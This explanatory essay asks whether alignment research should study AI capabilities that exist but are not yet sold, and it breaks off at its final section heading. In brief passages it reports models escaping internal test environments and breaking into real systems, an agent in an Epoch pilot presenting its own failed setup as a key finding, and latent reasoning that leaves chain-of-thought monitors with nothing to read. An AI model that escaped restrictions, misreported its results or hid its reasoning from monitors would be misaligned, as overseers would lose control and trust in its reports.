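# Should alignment work target AI capabilities that exist but are not yet in commercial use?

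## What is a commercially dormant capability?

A commercially dormant capability is something that researchers have shown an AI system or method can do, but that no one yet sells or uses widely. Identifying strangers from photographs was one for several years. Google built software for it, but "we withheld it", its executive chairman, Eric Schmidt, told a conference in May 2011 (Consumer Watchdog, *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?*). Facebook also built and held back a similar tool, according to the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill in *A secretive startup's quest to end privacy through facial recognition*. In 2017 a small start-up, Clearview AI, launched an app that identified people using billions of photographs copied from social media. Hill says Clearview made "an ethical breakthrough, not a technological one" (Harvard Gazette, *How facial-recognition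 app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties*, 2023).

AI safety researchers have to decide whether to study commercially dormant capabilities early, while nobody depends on them, or to work on systems already in use and turn to the dormant capabilities when a product appears. Either way, they commit years of work before they know whether they chose well. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

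### Three dates

Three dates are enough to describe how a capability reaches its users. The technical demonstration (t₀) is the first public evidence, such as a paper, a test or a prototype, that the capability works at all. Next comes the first commercial product that relies on it (t₁), and after that wide use (t₂). Two intervals follow:

- dormancy period = t₁ − t₀
- diffusion lag = t₂ − t₁

A revival is when a dormant method or capability enters products or becomes a main line of research again. It often falls on t₁, though research can pick up years before there is a product.

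For face search, one might date the first demonstration to 2011, commercial use to 2017 and wide use to 2020, which gives six years of dormancy and three of diffusion. None of these dates is as firm as it looks. The last rests on Clearview's own count of more than 600 law enforcement agencies that had started using its app within a year, which *Clearview AI and Facial Recognition* (Schneier, 2020) quotes from the New York Times. Whether that counts as wide use depends on which users one has in mind, since 600 agencies is a lot of police forces but their staff are a tiny part of the public. The length of dormancy depends on how well a system must work to count as a demonstration. Schmidt told a University of Minnesota audience that Google's system had a 50 percent chance of identifying someone from a front-on shot if at least 13 pictures of that person were online, the Star Tribune reported,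 while Clearview's marketing promised 99 percent accuracy. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but anyone who counts only the better system as a demonstration will get a shorter dormancy period.

The two intervals can differ greatly in length. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) warns against assuming that AI will spread as slowly as earlier technologies did, partly because ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. If a capability stays dormant for years and then spreads in weeks, anyone who starts alignment work at t₁ has almost no time to do it.

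Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND with language models doing most of the drafting, divide the path into similar stages: a capability exists, then it enters widely used products, then society measurably changes. They start counting earlier, when a system with the capability first exists, probably inside the company that made it. A dormancy period measured from the first public evidence leaves out any time the company kept the capability secret, so it can understate the true wait. They also argue that safety measures should respond to the first stage, because a dangerous capability can matter before many people have it, while labour policy can wait for the economic effects.

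### How the systems work

Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks, which are programs made of layers of small calculating units loosely modelled on brain cells. Each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. During training, an algorithm automatically adjusts the weights to reduce the program's errors on examples. Bengio and colleagues describe a first stage, pretraining, that runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage, post-training, refines the result, for instance by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). Computing power, or "compute", means the chips and the calculations they perform, and it is a large part of why a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

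A language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions or write software. Many now write out intermediate reasoning in words, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The extra steps take more computing power and help most with hard problems in mathematics, science and programming. They have also served as a safeguard, because a monitor can read them and catch a plan to break a rule, as Mills (2026) explains in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. A model can also work through several steps in its internal numbers without writing them out, which leaves a monitor with no text to read. Researchers call this latent reasoning or neuralese.

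Alignment work is research that aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. One method is reading a system's chain of thought. Preventing criminals from misusing an obedient system is a related but separate problem that some alignment researchers also work on.

### Where a capability can stall

Some capabilities never reach a large training run because hardly anyone works on the method behind them. Neural networks were once the standard example of such neglect. They had few adherents through much of the 1990s and 2000s, but since the early 2010s they have displaced most of their rivals. Sarma and colleagues use "dormant" for AI "winters", periods when research slows across the field, but a method can also be neglected during a boom. Bengio and colleagues report that most leading models now share one design, the transformer. The more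 effort goes into that design, the less remains for the alternatives. A neglected method often lacks a complement, something else it needs to be useful, such as computing power, data, a law or a change in how work is organised.

In other cases the system works but its owner does not release it, as with Google's face recognition. A more recent example is a research version of Claude, the language model of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports a result on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where the zeta function equals zero. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros lie where the hypothesis puts them, and the unreleased Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%. The paper and a computer-checkable proof were public in August 2026, but Anthropic did not release the model. Anthropic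 added that it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Mills reports that by late November one of Anthropic's mathematicians had presented such a proof, made with an unreleased research version of Claude.

Owners withhold systems for various reasons, including to improve safeguards against misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company had "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that spot attempts to use a model for harm. Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, but that model doesn't count as a dormant capability because an untrained model has no capabilities yet.

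In the remaining case, a model is on sale but its customers leave much of its ability unused. For example, someone might pay for a chatbot that can build software and only use it to reword emails. People usually call this gap between what existing AI systems can do and what people use them for "capability overhang". OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it a little differently, by the value that people, businesses and countries get from the systems. It reports that the typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much "thinking power", and so computing power, as the typical user. OpenAI sells that computing power, so it has an interest in the gap looking large. The figure also measures how intensively people use the model, which is only a rough guide to how many of its abilities they never use.

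These situations give very different amounts of warning. A neglected method has to attract people and usually a lot of hardware before it can affect anyone, and outsiders can often see that happening. A withheld system can reach the market as soon as its owner decides to release it or a less scrupulous competitor builds its own. An unused ability of a model already on sale can come into use as soon as one customer thinks of trying it.

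### Use without a market

A commercially dormant capability can still get plenty of use outside the market, first by its developers. Bengio and colleagues distinguish external deployment, to customers or the public, from internal deployment, in which a company uses a system for its own purposes. Mills reports, from more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their released ones. Claims from unnamed insiders are weak evidence by themselves, but published results support them, at least in mathematics.

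Such systems can do harm even without customers. Mills blames unreleased models for some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Johnson, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others got out of internal testing environments during the summer of 2026, and in some cases broke into real systems while trying to complete a task. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

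A company can also use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has said it will, as an experiment, wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. The rule makes sense only because such internal use can begin well before the model is sold.

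Use by police forces and armies is harder to observe. Clearview launched in 2017, Hill first learned of it from a legal memo in 2019, and she published the first major story about it in 2020. Until then, an outsider would have called face search dormant, although the company was quietly signing up users. Soon after the story appeared, hackers stole Clearview's client list. According to Fortune (2020), BuzzFeed reported that the list included 2,200 law enforcement agencies, and clients outside law enforcement had included Walmart and the NBA. Clearview also had a use in war. The Harvard Gazette reports that the law professor Jonathan Zittrain asked an audience about using it to identify Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine so that their bodies could be returned to their families.

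Criminals and governments can also use abilities that a product's maker never meant to sell. Bengio and colleagues describe people using AI systems for scams, fraud and blackmail, and state-associated groups using AI tools in cyber operations. The model is a commercial success, but its ability to help a blackmailer has no legitimate market. Anyone who tracks only product launches will miss cases like these.

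### Hype

In everyday speech, the opposite of a dormant capability is a hyped one. Used neutrally, the word means that a capability receives a large share of money and attention, whether or not it deserves them. General-purpose AI models are hyped in this sense. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

A capability can get wide attention without being on sale, or be on sale with little attention. The Claude that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis drew wide attention although nobody could buy it. PimEyes, a face-search service with 2.8 billion faces in its database, was open to anyone for about $30 a month in 2023 but, as Hill remarked at the time, had attracted much less notice than Clearview. A researcher who wants to avoid popular topics may therefore choose different projects from one who wants to study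 capabilities before they are sold.

### Why the timing matters

Alignment researchers are few compared with the people who build and sell AI, and their methods mature slowly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he began working on AI's risks in 2016. Mills reports that ten years later, researchers had still not found technical ways to control the most advanced models. Companies can gain a little time by slowing down. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz.

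Lead time is how long safety research takes to produce a usable method and get it adopted. Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard against face search had a lead time of three years. Researchers who began after Schmidt's remark in 2011 would have finished in 2014, three years before Clearview launched. If they had begun at the launch in 2017, they would have finished in 2020, when hundreds of police forces were already using the app. And because Clearview launched in secret, researchers who waited until they could read about the product in a newspaper would have started in 2020 and finished in 2023.

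That arithmetic overstates the benefit of starting early, because it assumes that work on the 2011 system would fit the 2017 one. Carry-over is the share of safety work done before deployment that is still useful on the system eventually deployed. Hill credits advances in neural networks for the face recognition tools that anyone can now build with, so a defence tuned to Google's older software might have needed rebuilding. If half of the work carried over, and that halved the time still needed, a team that resumed in 2017 would have finished in mid-2018. If none did, the team would have lost three years that it could have spent on systems people were already using.

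Some early work stays useful longer. In 2008, three years before Schmidt disclosed that Google was withholding face recognition technology, Illinois passed a law that requires companies to get a person's consent before using data about their face. The law is not alignment work, but it did not depend on guessing which company would build the software, and Hill reports that it has caused Clearview a good deal of trouble.

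## If a capability is not in use, does it really exist?

Researchers who start work on a capability before it is in commercial use need some assurance that it exists. If an AI system could do valuable work, somebody would probably pay for it, so a lack of customers looks like evidence that it can't. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws this conclusion about most office work in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, writing, "Economic diffusion lag is cope for missing capabilities" (Patel, 2025), where "cope" is slang for a comforting excuse. Others blame the lack of customers on slow organisations, or on users who haven't discovered what the systems they have can do.

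### Patel's argument

Written out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Firms absorb skilled newcomers quickly.
2. An AI system with a skilled person's abilities would be easier to absorb than a person.
3. Outside coding, firms have not absorbed AI on anything like that scale.
4. Therefore the systems lack abilities that the work requires.

The comparison with newcomers comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher who expects a new kind of AI to supply the missing abilities. Patel quotes the question Byrnes asks people who think technology must spread slowly: how do experienced, enterprising immigrants join an economy straight away? Byrnes says that however they do it, artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be able to do it too. Patel defines AGI as an AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

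Such a system would have advantages that no immigrant has. It could read a company's whole archive of messages and files in minutes and take on the skills of the AI workers already there. Employers struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive. With AI workers, a firm that had vetted one copy of a model could start another. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so Patel thinks firms would spend trillions on AI workers if they existed. He estimated that AI companies' actual revenue was four orders of magnitude below that level.

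The main ability Patel finds missing is learning on the job. He describes a dinner with a biologist whose recent work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said that one could easily train a model for that. Patel replies that a model would need a separate training run for each laboratory's way of preparing slides, and another for the next small task, whereas a person picks these things up from experience and a colleague's comments.

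Poor sales show at most that AI systems lack some ability that a good employee has. If they could do everything a skilled immigrant can, their poor sales would be hard to explain. But a model might read slides superbly and still go unsold because it can't remember a correction from last week. Most unused capabilities are single abilities like reading slides, and lack of use is much weaker evidence that a single ability is absent. Google's face recognition, for example, had no customers in 2011 because Google withheld it.

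Immigrants also arrive in an economy built for people. Firms already have contracts, payrolls and managers for them, and courts know who is responsible when they make a mistake. Skilled people have to wait too when these arrangements are missing. For example, a foreign surgeon who is able to operate may still need a licence first.

### Slow organisations and unused abilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such arrangements explain most of the delay. Their essay and newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* divide the path from invention to effect into four stages: developers improve a model, companies build products on it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model does little to speed up the last two. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology,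 although everyone involved can see the drawbacks.

Their most awkward fact for Patel concerns the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after OpenAI released them, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Then OpenAI launched GPT-5, which came with an automatic switch that chose a model for the user, and use of thinking models went up dramatically. The ability had been there all along, behind a menu. (The figure doesn't tell us how many of the other 99% had a question that needed much thought.)

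Sarma and colleagues cite ChatGPT's first 100 million users in two months as evidence of fast adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that a year later the total was apparently only 200 million. They attribute the early rush to curiosity and consider two months too short for anyone to have changed how they work. The newsletter Interconnects similarly places AI in the first half-decade of a fifty-year process.

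In January 2026, OpenAI claimed that there was a capability overhang and attributed it more to how people use AI. It says its power users apply the most advanced abilities to a wider range of tasks and can therefore produce more valuable work. As a remedy, it proposes broader access to AI tools and computing power, with every person, business and country getting a "slice of compute". The claim needs evidence from other sources, because OpenAI sells both and would probably say much the same whether the overhang was large or small.

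It is hard to get that support from usage figures, because both accounts predict low use. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same ambiguity arises whenever users find a model worse than its test scores. The users may not know how to get the tested performance out of it, as OpenAI would suggest, or the test may not represent real work, which is closer to Patel's view.

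### Succeeding once, on a benchmark, and reliably

A single success shows that a system can do a task under at least one set of conditions. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks, measures average performance across many tasks. Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds when the same kind of task recurs in ordinary use. Systems with the same benchmark score can differ in reliability. A system that scores 50% might do the same half of the tasks every time, or it might do every task half of the time. A company could already sell the first system for the tasks it can do, but someone would need to check everything the second one did.

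Long tasks make unreliability worse. Suppose that a job has 20 steps, that a system gets each one right 95% of the time, and that a single error ruins the job. If the errors are independent, the chance of finishing is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36%. To finish 95% of such jobs, the system would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time. Checking helps a lot. If the system notices half of its errors and gets one more try at each of those steps, its success rate per step rises to about 97.4%, and it finishes about 59% of the jobs.

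Real work also has a threshold below which partial success is worth little. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research group, do regularly, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, but the staff would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. However, the group dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch has partly automated that step. Patel would expect a firm to do this once a capability really exists, although a small group of AI researchers is unusually willing to adopt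 AI.

Averages also hide what researchers call jaggedness, which means that a model can be far better than people at one thing and worse at another. Morris and colleagues measure it by how many standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores vary) a model scores above or below the human average. On a mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, while experts averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so the model was (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 ≈ 2 standard deviations above average. On a set of visual puzzles, it was about 1 below. A model like this will do badly at a job that needs both abilities, however good it is at mathematics.

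### The Remote Labor Index

Testing AI on real work without an employer involved would help separate the two accounts. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes close to such a test. It contains 240 projects, collected mostly by paying freelancers for work they had already done. The projects include architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Half of them took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work.

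An AI agent (a model that can use software tools over many steps) receives the brief and files and produces its own version of the project. Three people compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. It can be measured without any office reorganising or any manager approving a purchase.

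In October 2025, three months before OpenAI announced its overhang, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Those projects, about six in all, were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Across the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. Failures included a video that ran for 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. A client couldn't have fixed that by changing how the firm works. For this kind of work, at that date, Patel was right and there was very little overhang.

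Scores then rose, with Claude Fable 5 reaching 15.8% by mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 17.9% for Fable 5.1, released at the start of September, and 41.3% for Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. That is an increase from six projects to nearly a hundred in thirteen months.

Part of the improvement came from changes in how the agents were set up. Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations, describes a limit of $30 per project for the early agents. The Center for AI Safety later raised it to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, and gave each agent up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. It also added another agent to criticise the work as a demanding client would, which improved the results. Even in the original study, GPT-5 scored 0.8% when it worked through a graphical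 screen and 1.7% when it typed commands. Some of the ability that testers measured in 2026 may therefore have existed earlier but needed better tools and more money to show. This is a real overhang, though a client would have had to build a lot of software to exploit it.

The Center for AI Safety also found that agents' success rates on the index were flat or rose slightly with the time a human had needed. If projects were chains of independent steps, as the arithmetic about steps assumes, agents should fail more often on longer ones. Current models can finish in minutes some work that would take a person hours, such as digital art, but still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. A single missing ability seems to matter more here than the number of steps.

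### What the rise does to Patel's argument

Fable 5.2's score doesn't refute what Patel wrote in December 2025. If anything, the old scores confirm his diagnosis, since agents failed almost everything even without organisational obstacles. A model that scores 41.3% is also not a complete worker, because a client who can't tell in advance which four projects in ten will succeed has to check all ten. The index leaves out work with a team or with a client who responds, where learning on the job matters most, so a model could score 100% and still have the gap Patel describes.

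Other tests of the same model had similar results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the Epoch exercise with six models, including those two, and none met the standard for an employee. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI for tasks done on a computer, but adds that most actual jobs also involve a lot of other work.

The rise does weaken Patel's argument as a forecast. Someone who concluded in late 2025 that AI couldn't do freelance work, and planned on that basis, would have been badly out of date within a year. Low use is some evidence of what systems could do when buyers last checked. But Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 came out ten weeks apart, and the automation rate more than doubled from one to the other. Hardly any firms change their suppliers in ten weeks, let alone their procedures, so at this pace low use would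 be weak evidence about the newest model even if Patel were right about everything else.

If missing ability was the main obstacle, spending on AI for design, animation and similar work should jump soon, as Epoch's use of AI for charts did. If organisations are the obstacle, clients will keep hiring people for projects that an agent could do. The index can't show which account is right, because it measures whether agents can do the work, not whether anyone gives it to them.

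### A graded test

Much of the quarrel comes from using "exists" for several different things. Four grades keep them apart:

| Grade | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Shown once | The system has done it at least once, and someone has checked the result |
| Repeated by others | People outside the original team have got the same result |
| Reliable | It works often enough on ordinary cases that users needn't check everything |
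| Affordable | A usable result costs less than the alternative, including failed attempts and checking |

Even the lowest grade needs care. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, while human judges put it at 6.25%. Having outsiders repeat the tests guards against such mistakes, and they can do this before a product is released. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but has looser safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

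Commercial use depends mostly on whether a system is reliable and affordable. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 limit on every project and succeeded on 15.8% of them, each accepted project would have cost about $950, compared with an average human price of $633. At a success rate of 41.3%, the same spending would come to about $363 per accepted project. Running the agent actually costs less, because many projects don't reach the limit, but someone also has to be paid to identify the acceptable work. Price can keep even a reliable system out of use. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already can't justify the cost of Fable 5.2. Conversely, a less reliable system can still be used if its output is easy to check. A programmer can run code and throw away what fails, which may partly explain why coding was Patel's exception.

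For safety purposes, a capability can count as existing even if an AI system has shown it only once. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of breaking into a certain computer each time it tries. No security firm would buy it, but a criminal who can make 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), and will know when it has worked. The calculation assumes that failed attempts take few resources and go unnoticed. These assumptions fit hacking better than making a biological weapon, where reliable advice matters more because each attempt takes materials and time and a failure may not reveal what went wrong.

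Developers already assess some dangerous capabilities before customers use them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, before releasing Mythos 5.1, the company concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The same reasoning applies to a model's own misbehaviour. If agents carry out a million tasks a day and break out of their restrictions in one task out of 100,000, they will do so about ten times a day, but a test of a few hundred tasks will probably miss it.

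## How long did earlier technologies wait between invention and use?

Countries have adopted major technologies an average of about 45 years after their invention, according to *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. The 45-year figure is an average across countries, including late adopters, so it doesn't measure how long a technology waited before its first use anywhere. It therefore doesn't show that safety researchers could leave most unsold capabilities alone for decades.

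### What the 45 years measure

Nobody wrote down the day on which Argentina adopted the steamship, so Comin and Hobijn infer such dates from the shape of a curve. A draft of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), explains how. They treat a technology as a stream of improved versions. While a country has only a few versions, each new one adds a lot to its use of the technology. Later ones add less, so use climbs steeply at first and then flattens. After allowing for national income and a steady trend, they expect the logarithm of use to follow a multiple of

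ln(t − T)

where t is the current year and T is the year in which the country adopted the technology. The slope of this curve is proportional to 1/(t − T), which makes it ten times as steep five years after adoption as fifty years after. A country whose curve is still flattening quickly must therefore have started recently. If v is the year of invention, the adoption lag is

D = T − v

For steam and motor ships, the invention date used is 1788, the year of the first American steamboat patent. The adoption dates estimated from the curves are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria, so the lags range from 25 to 171 years.

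For almost a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology, the method implied that the country had adopted the technology more than ten years before it was invented. Comin and Hobijn dropped those cases and a few imprecise ones. In the draft, the remaining lags have a mean of 47 years and a median of 35.

These are averages over countries, and the leading country usually waits much less. The draft gives each technology's average lag and how far the United States was ahead of it. Subtracting one from the other gives the American lag:

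| Technology | Year the count starts | Average lag (years) | US lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 25 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | 2 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 20 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 15 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 15 | 10 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 8 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 5 |

The last column is the better guide to how much warning safety researchers might get, since a dangerous capability can do harm in one country before others adopt it. But the column doesn't measure dormancy periods. The count for electricity starts with the first commercial power station, in New York, after the dormancy period had ended. The count for mobile phones starts with the first call from a portable handset, about a decade before anyone could buy one.

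A technology invented ten years later reached countries 4.3 years faster on average. Part of this speed-up may come from the data ending in 2003. A country needed more than ten yearly observations to be included, so one that first connected to the internet in 2000 isn't in the sample, and its long wait doesn't count. But Comin and Hobijn found nearly the same trend among technologies from before 1950, where the cut-off matters much less, so the cut-off probably doesn't explain all of the speed-up.

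Later studies reached similar averages, but they are weak confirmation because they share much of the same data and method. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) found an average of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), written for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the list to 31 technologies, again in 139 countries, and found an average of 41 years. Its figure for electric cars, 37 years, depends heavily on the starting date. The paper counts from a 1973 General Motors prototype, although Americans were already driving electric cars around 1900.

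Comin and Mestieri also measured when a technology arrives in a country separately from how much people use it. Over two centuries, poor countries narrowed the gap in arrival times but fell further behind in intensity of use, which averaged 47% of the Western level. Fink and colleagues found the reverse for mobile networks, with developing economies at 135% of the advanced-economy level for 4G. However, their 4G data measure network coverage, so they include people who don't own a phone.

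### Inventions that are still waiting

Fink and colleagues say they chose "major technologies that are widely adopted" in rich and poor economies. That choice makes sense for a study of why incomes differ, but it leaves out every invention that nobody adopted.

Suppose that there are ten inventions. Four come into use after 10, 20, 30 and 40 years, and six are still unused after 50. The average wait among the successes is

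(10 + 20 + 30 + 40) / 4 = 25 years

Only two of the ten inventions would be in use after 25 years, so the median wait is longer than that. Someone who took 25 years as typical might expect about half to be in use by then.

A better estimate also counts the years that the six unadopted inventions have gone unused. The ten inventions have waited a total of 100 + (6 × 50) = 400 years, and four were adopted, or one for every 100 years of waiting. If the chance of adoption were the same every year, the expected wait would be 100 years, four times the average for the inventions that were adopted. That assumption is generous, because an invention that has gone unused for 50 years may be useless.

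Anecdotes have a different bias. People retell the story of the fax machine because the machine took so long to come into use, and they find inventions that went on sale within a year dull by comparison. Famous cases are therefore useful for learning what causes delays, but not for estimating how common long delays are.

### Four long waits

Electric motors were on sale long before they changed how factories worked. History News Network retells the economic historian Paul David's explanation from his 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but in 1900 there was little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove all the machines through belts, so builders stacked the floors around it. Owners gained little by replacing the engine with one big electric motor and keeping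 the belts. They gained more by giving each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work. That often required a new building, and few owners wanted to abandon a sound one.

American factories took decades to switch to electric motors. The motors accounted for 5% of factory horsepower in 1899, 25% in 1909, 55% in 1919 and 82% in 1929 (Atack and Bateman, *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*). Productivity growth sped up in nearly every branch of American manufacturing in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

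Alexander Bain patented a fax machine in 1843, but faxing didn't catch on until the 1980s, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's interview with the historian Jonathan Coopersmith. Most of that delay came after fax first entered commercial use. Giovanni Caselli opened a commercial service in France in the 1860s, and Technology and Society notes that newspapers and armed forces had used fax since the First World War.

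A fax machine is useless unless other people have compatible ones. Among 1,000 owners of compatible machines, 499,500 pairs can exchange pages, but only 49,500 pairs can if the machines are split evenly among ten incompatible makes. Berkeley Research Group's *Nervous System* (2018) links wide adoption to the standards of the late 1970s and early 1980s, well after Xerox launched a modern machine in 1964. Large companies may also have slowed adoption because fax would have threatened their existing business, according to Fox's *Faxed* (2020), a summary of Coopersmith's book.

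The videophone was delayed mainly by poor quality. The American telephone company AT&T demonstrated a call with one-way video in 1927 and opened public Picturephone booths in 1964. In 1970 it began offering the service to offices in Pittsburgh for $160 a month, but few signed up. It tried again in 1992 with a $1,500 videophone for ordinary telephone lines, which could carry only a small, jerky picture. Video calls became common in the 2000s and 2010s, once people had fast internet connections and cameras in their computers and phones. People may have rejected the early videophones only because they were expensive, had a poor picture, and were owned by hardly anyone they knew, though an observer in 1975 might have concluded that people didn't want to see each other on the telephone.

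Wheeled suitcases needed no new science. A few inventors put wheels on luggage, but for decades hardly anyone tried to make a business of it, probably because porters and shorter walks made the idea less attractive before mass air travel. Bernard Sadow, who worked for an American luggage company, applied for a patent on a wheeled suitcase in 1970. Macy's was soon selling it, so the wait counted from his design was a matter of months. In 1987 an airline pilot, Robert Plath, designed the upright version with a long handle that most travellers now use. Most of the delay came before there was a product to notice, so a 1960 list of promising but unsold technologies would probably have missed the wheeled suitcase.

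### Technologies that people held back

In other cases, people delay a technology on purpose. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on case studies in which Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the group, examined geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials.

One form of geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts its direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and its global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. The benefits are uncertain, partly because nobody has tested the method at scale. Before 2006, a taboo among scientists kept publications to one or two a year. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo that year, and by 2009 more than 50 papers a year were appearing. Researchers tried to run two outdoor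 experiments between 2010 and 2023, but neither went ahead. Governments are reluctant to use the method without such experiments, while opponents object to the experiments partly because nobody has shown that the method is safe.

Support and opposition have both grown since then. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency led an increase in public funding in 2025 with a £57 million programme, according to Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering the Stratosphere*. Between 2024 and 2026, many American state legislatures introduced bills to ban or strictly regulate outdoor research and use, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026).

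Nuclear power met resistance after it was on the market, and countries with access to the same technology made different choices. AI Impacts reports that France gets 70% of its electricity from nuclear plants, while Italy closed all four of its plants after a 1987 referendum. In the United States, stricter and frequently changing safety rules made construction much more expensive. Reactors started in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those from the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. With fewer new plants, builders also got less practice at keeping costs down.

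Accidents added to the resistance. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, cites an analysis that links the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. American costs were already rising, so the accident can't be the only cause of the fall. Nuclear power is now reviving. In *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry*, the AI Now Institute says the revival almost exclusively serves AI's demand for electricity.

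In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, for instance to test a vaccine. The idea dates back at least to 1796, when Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine on an eight-year-old boy, according to PharmaVoice. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. But British officials did not take their step towards one until 17 February 2021, when several vaccines were already in use (Burrell, 2021, *First, Do Harm*). AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* attributes the delay to the incentives of ethics boards, which are blamed if a volunteer dies but get little credit if a vaccine arrives sooner. The trials are legal but rare, with about 30 starting each year, or 2% of trials for infectious diseases, according to PharmaVoice.

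AI Impacts itself doubts that restraint explains all of the delay, because the people who could have used the technologies might not have profited much. A company that finishes a vaccine a month early may not sell more doses, and nobody pays a nuclear plant's owner for preventing deaths from coal smoke.

### What carries over to AI

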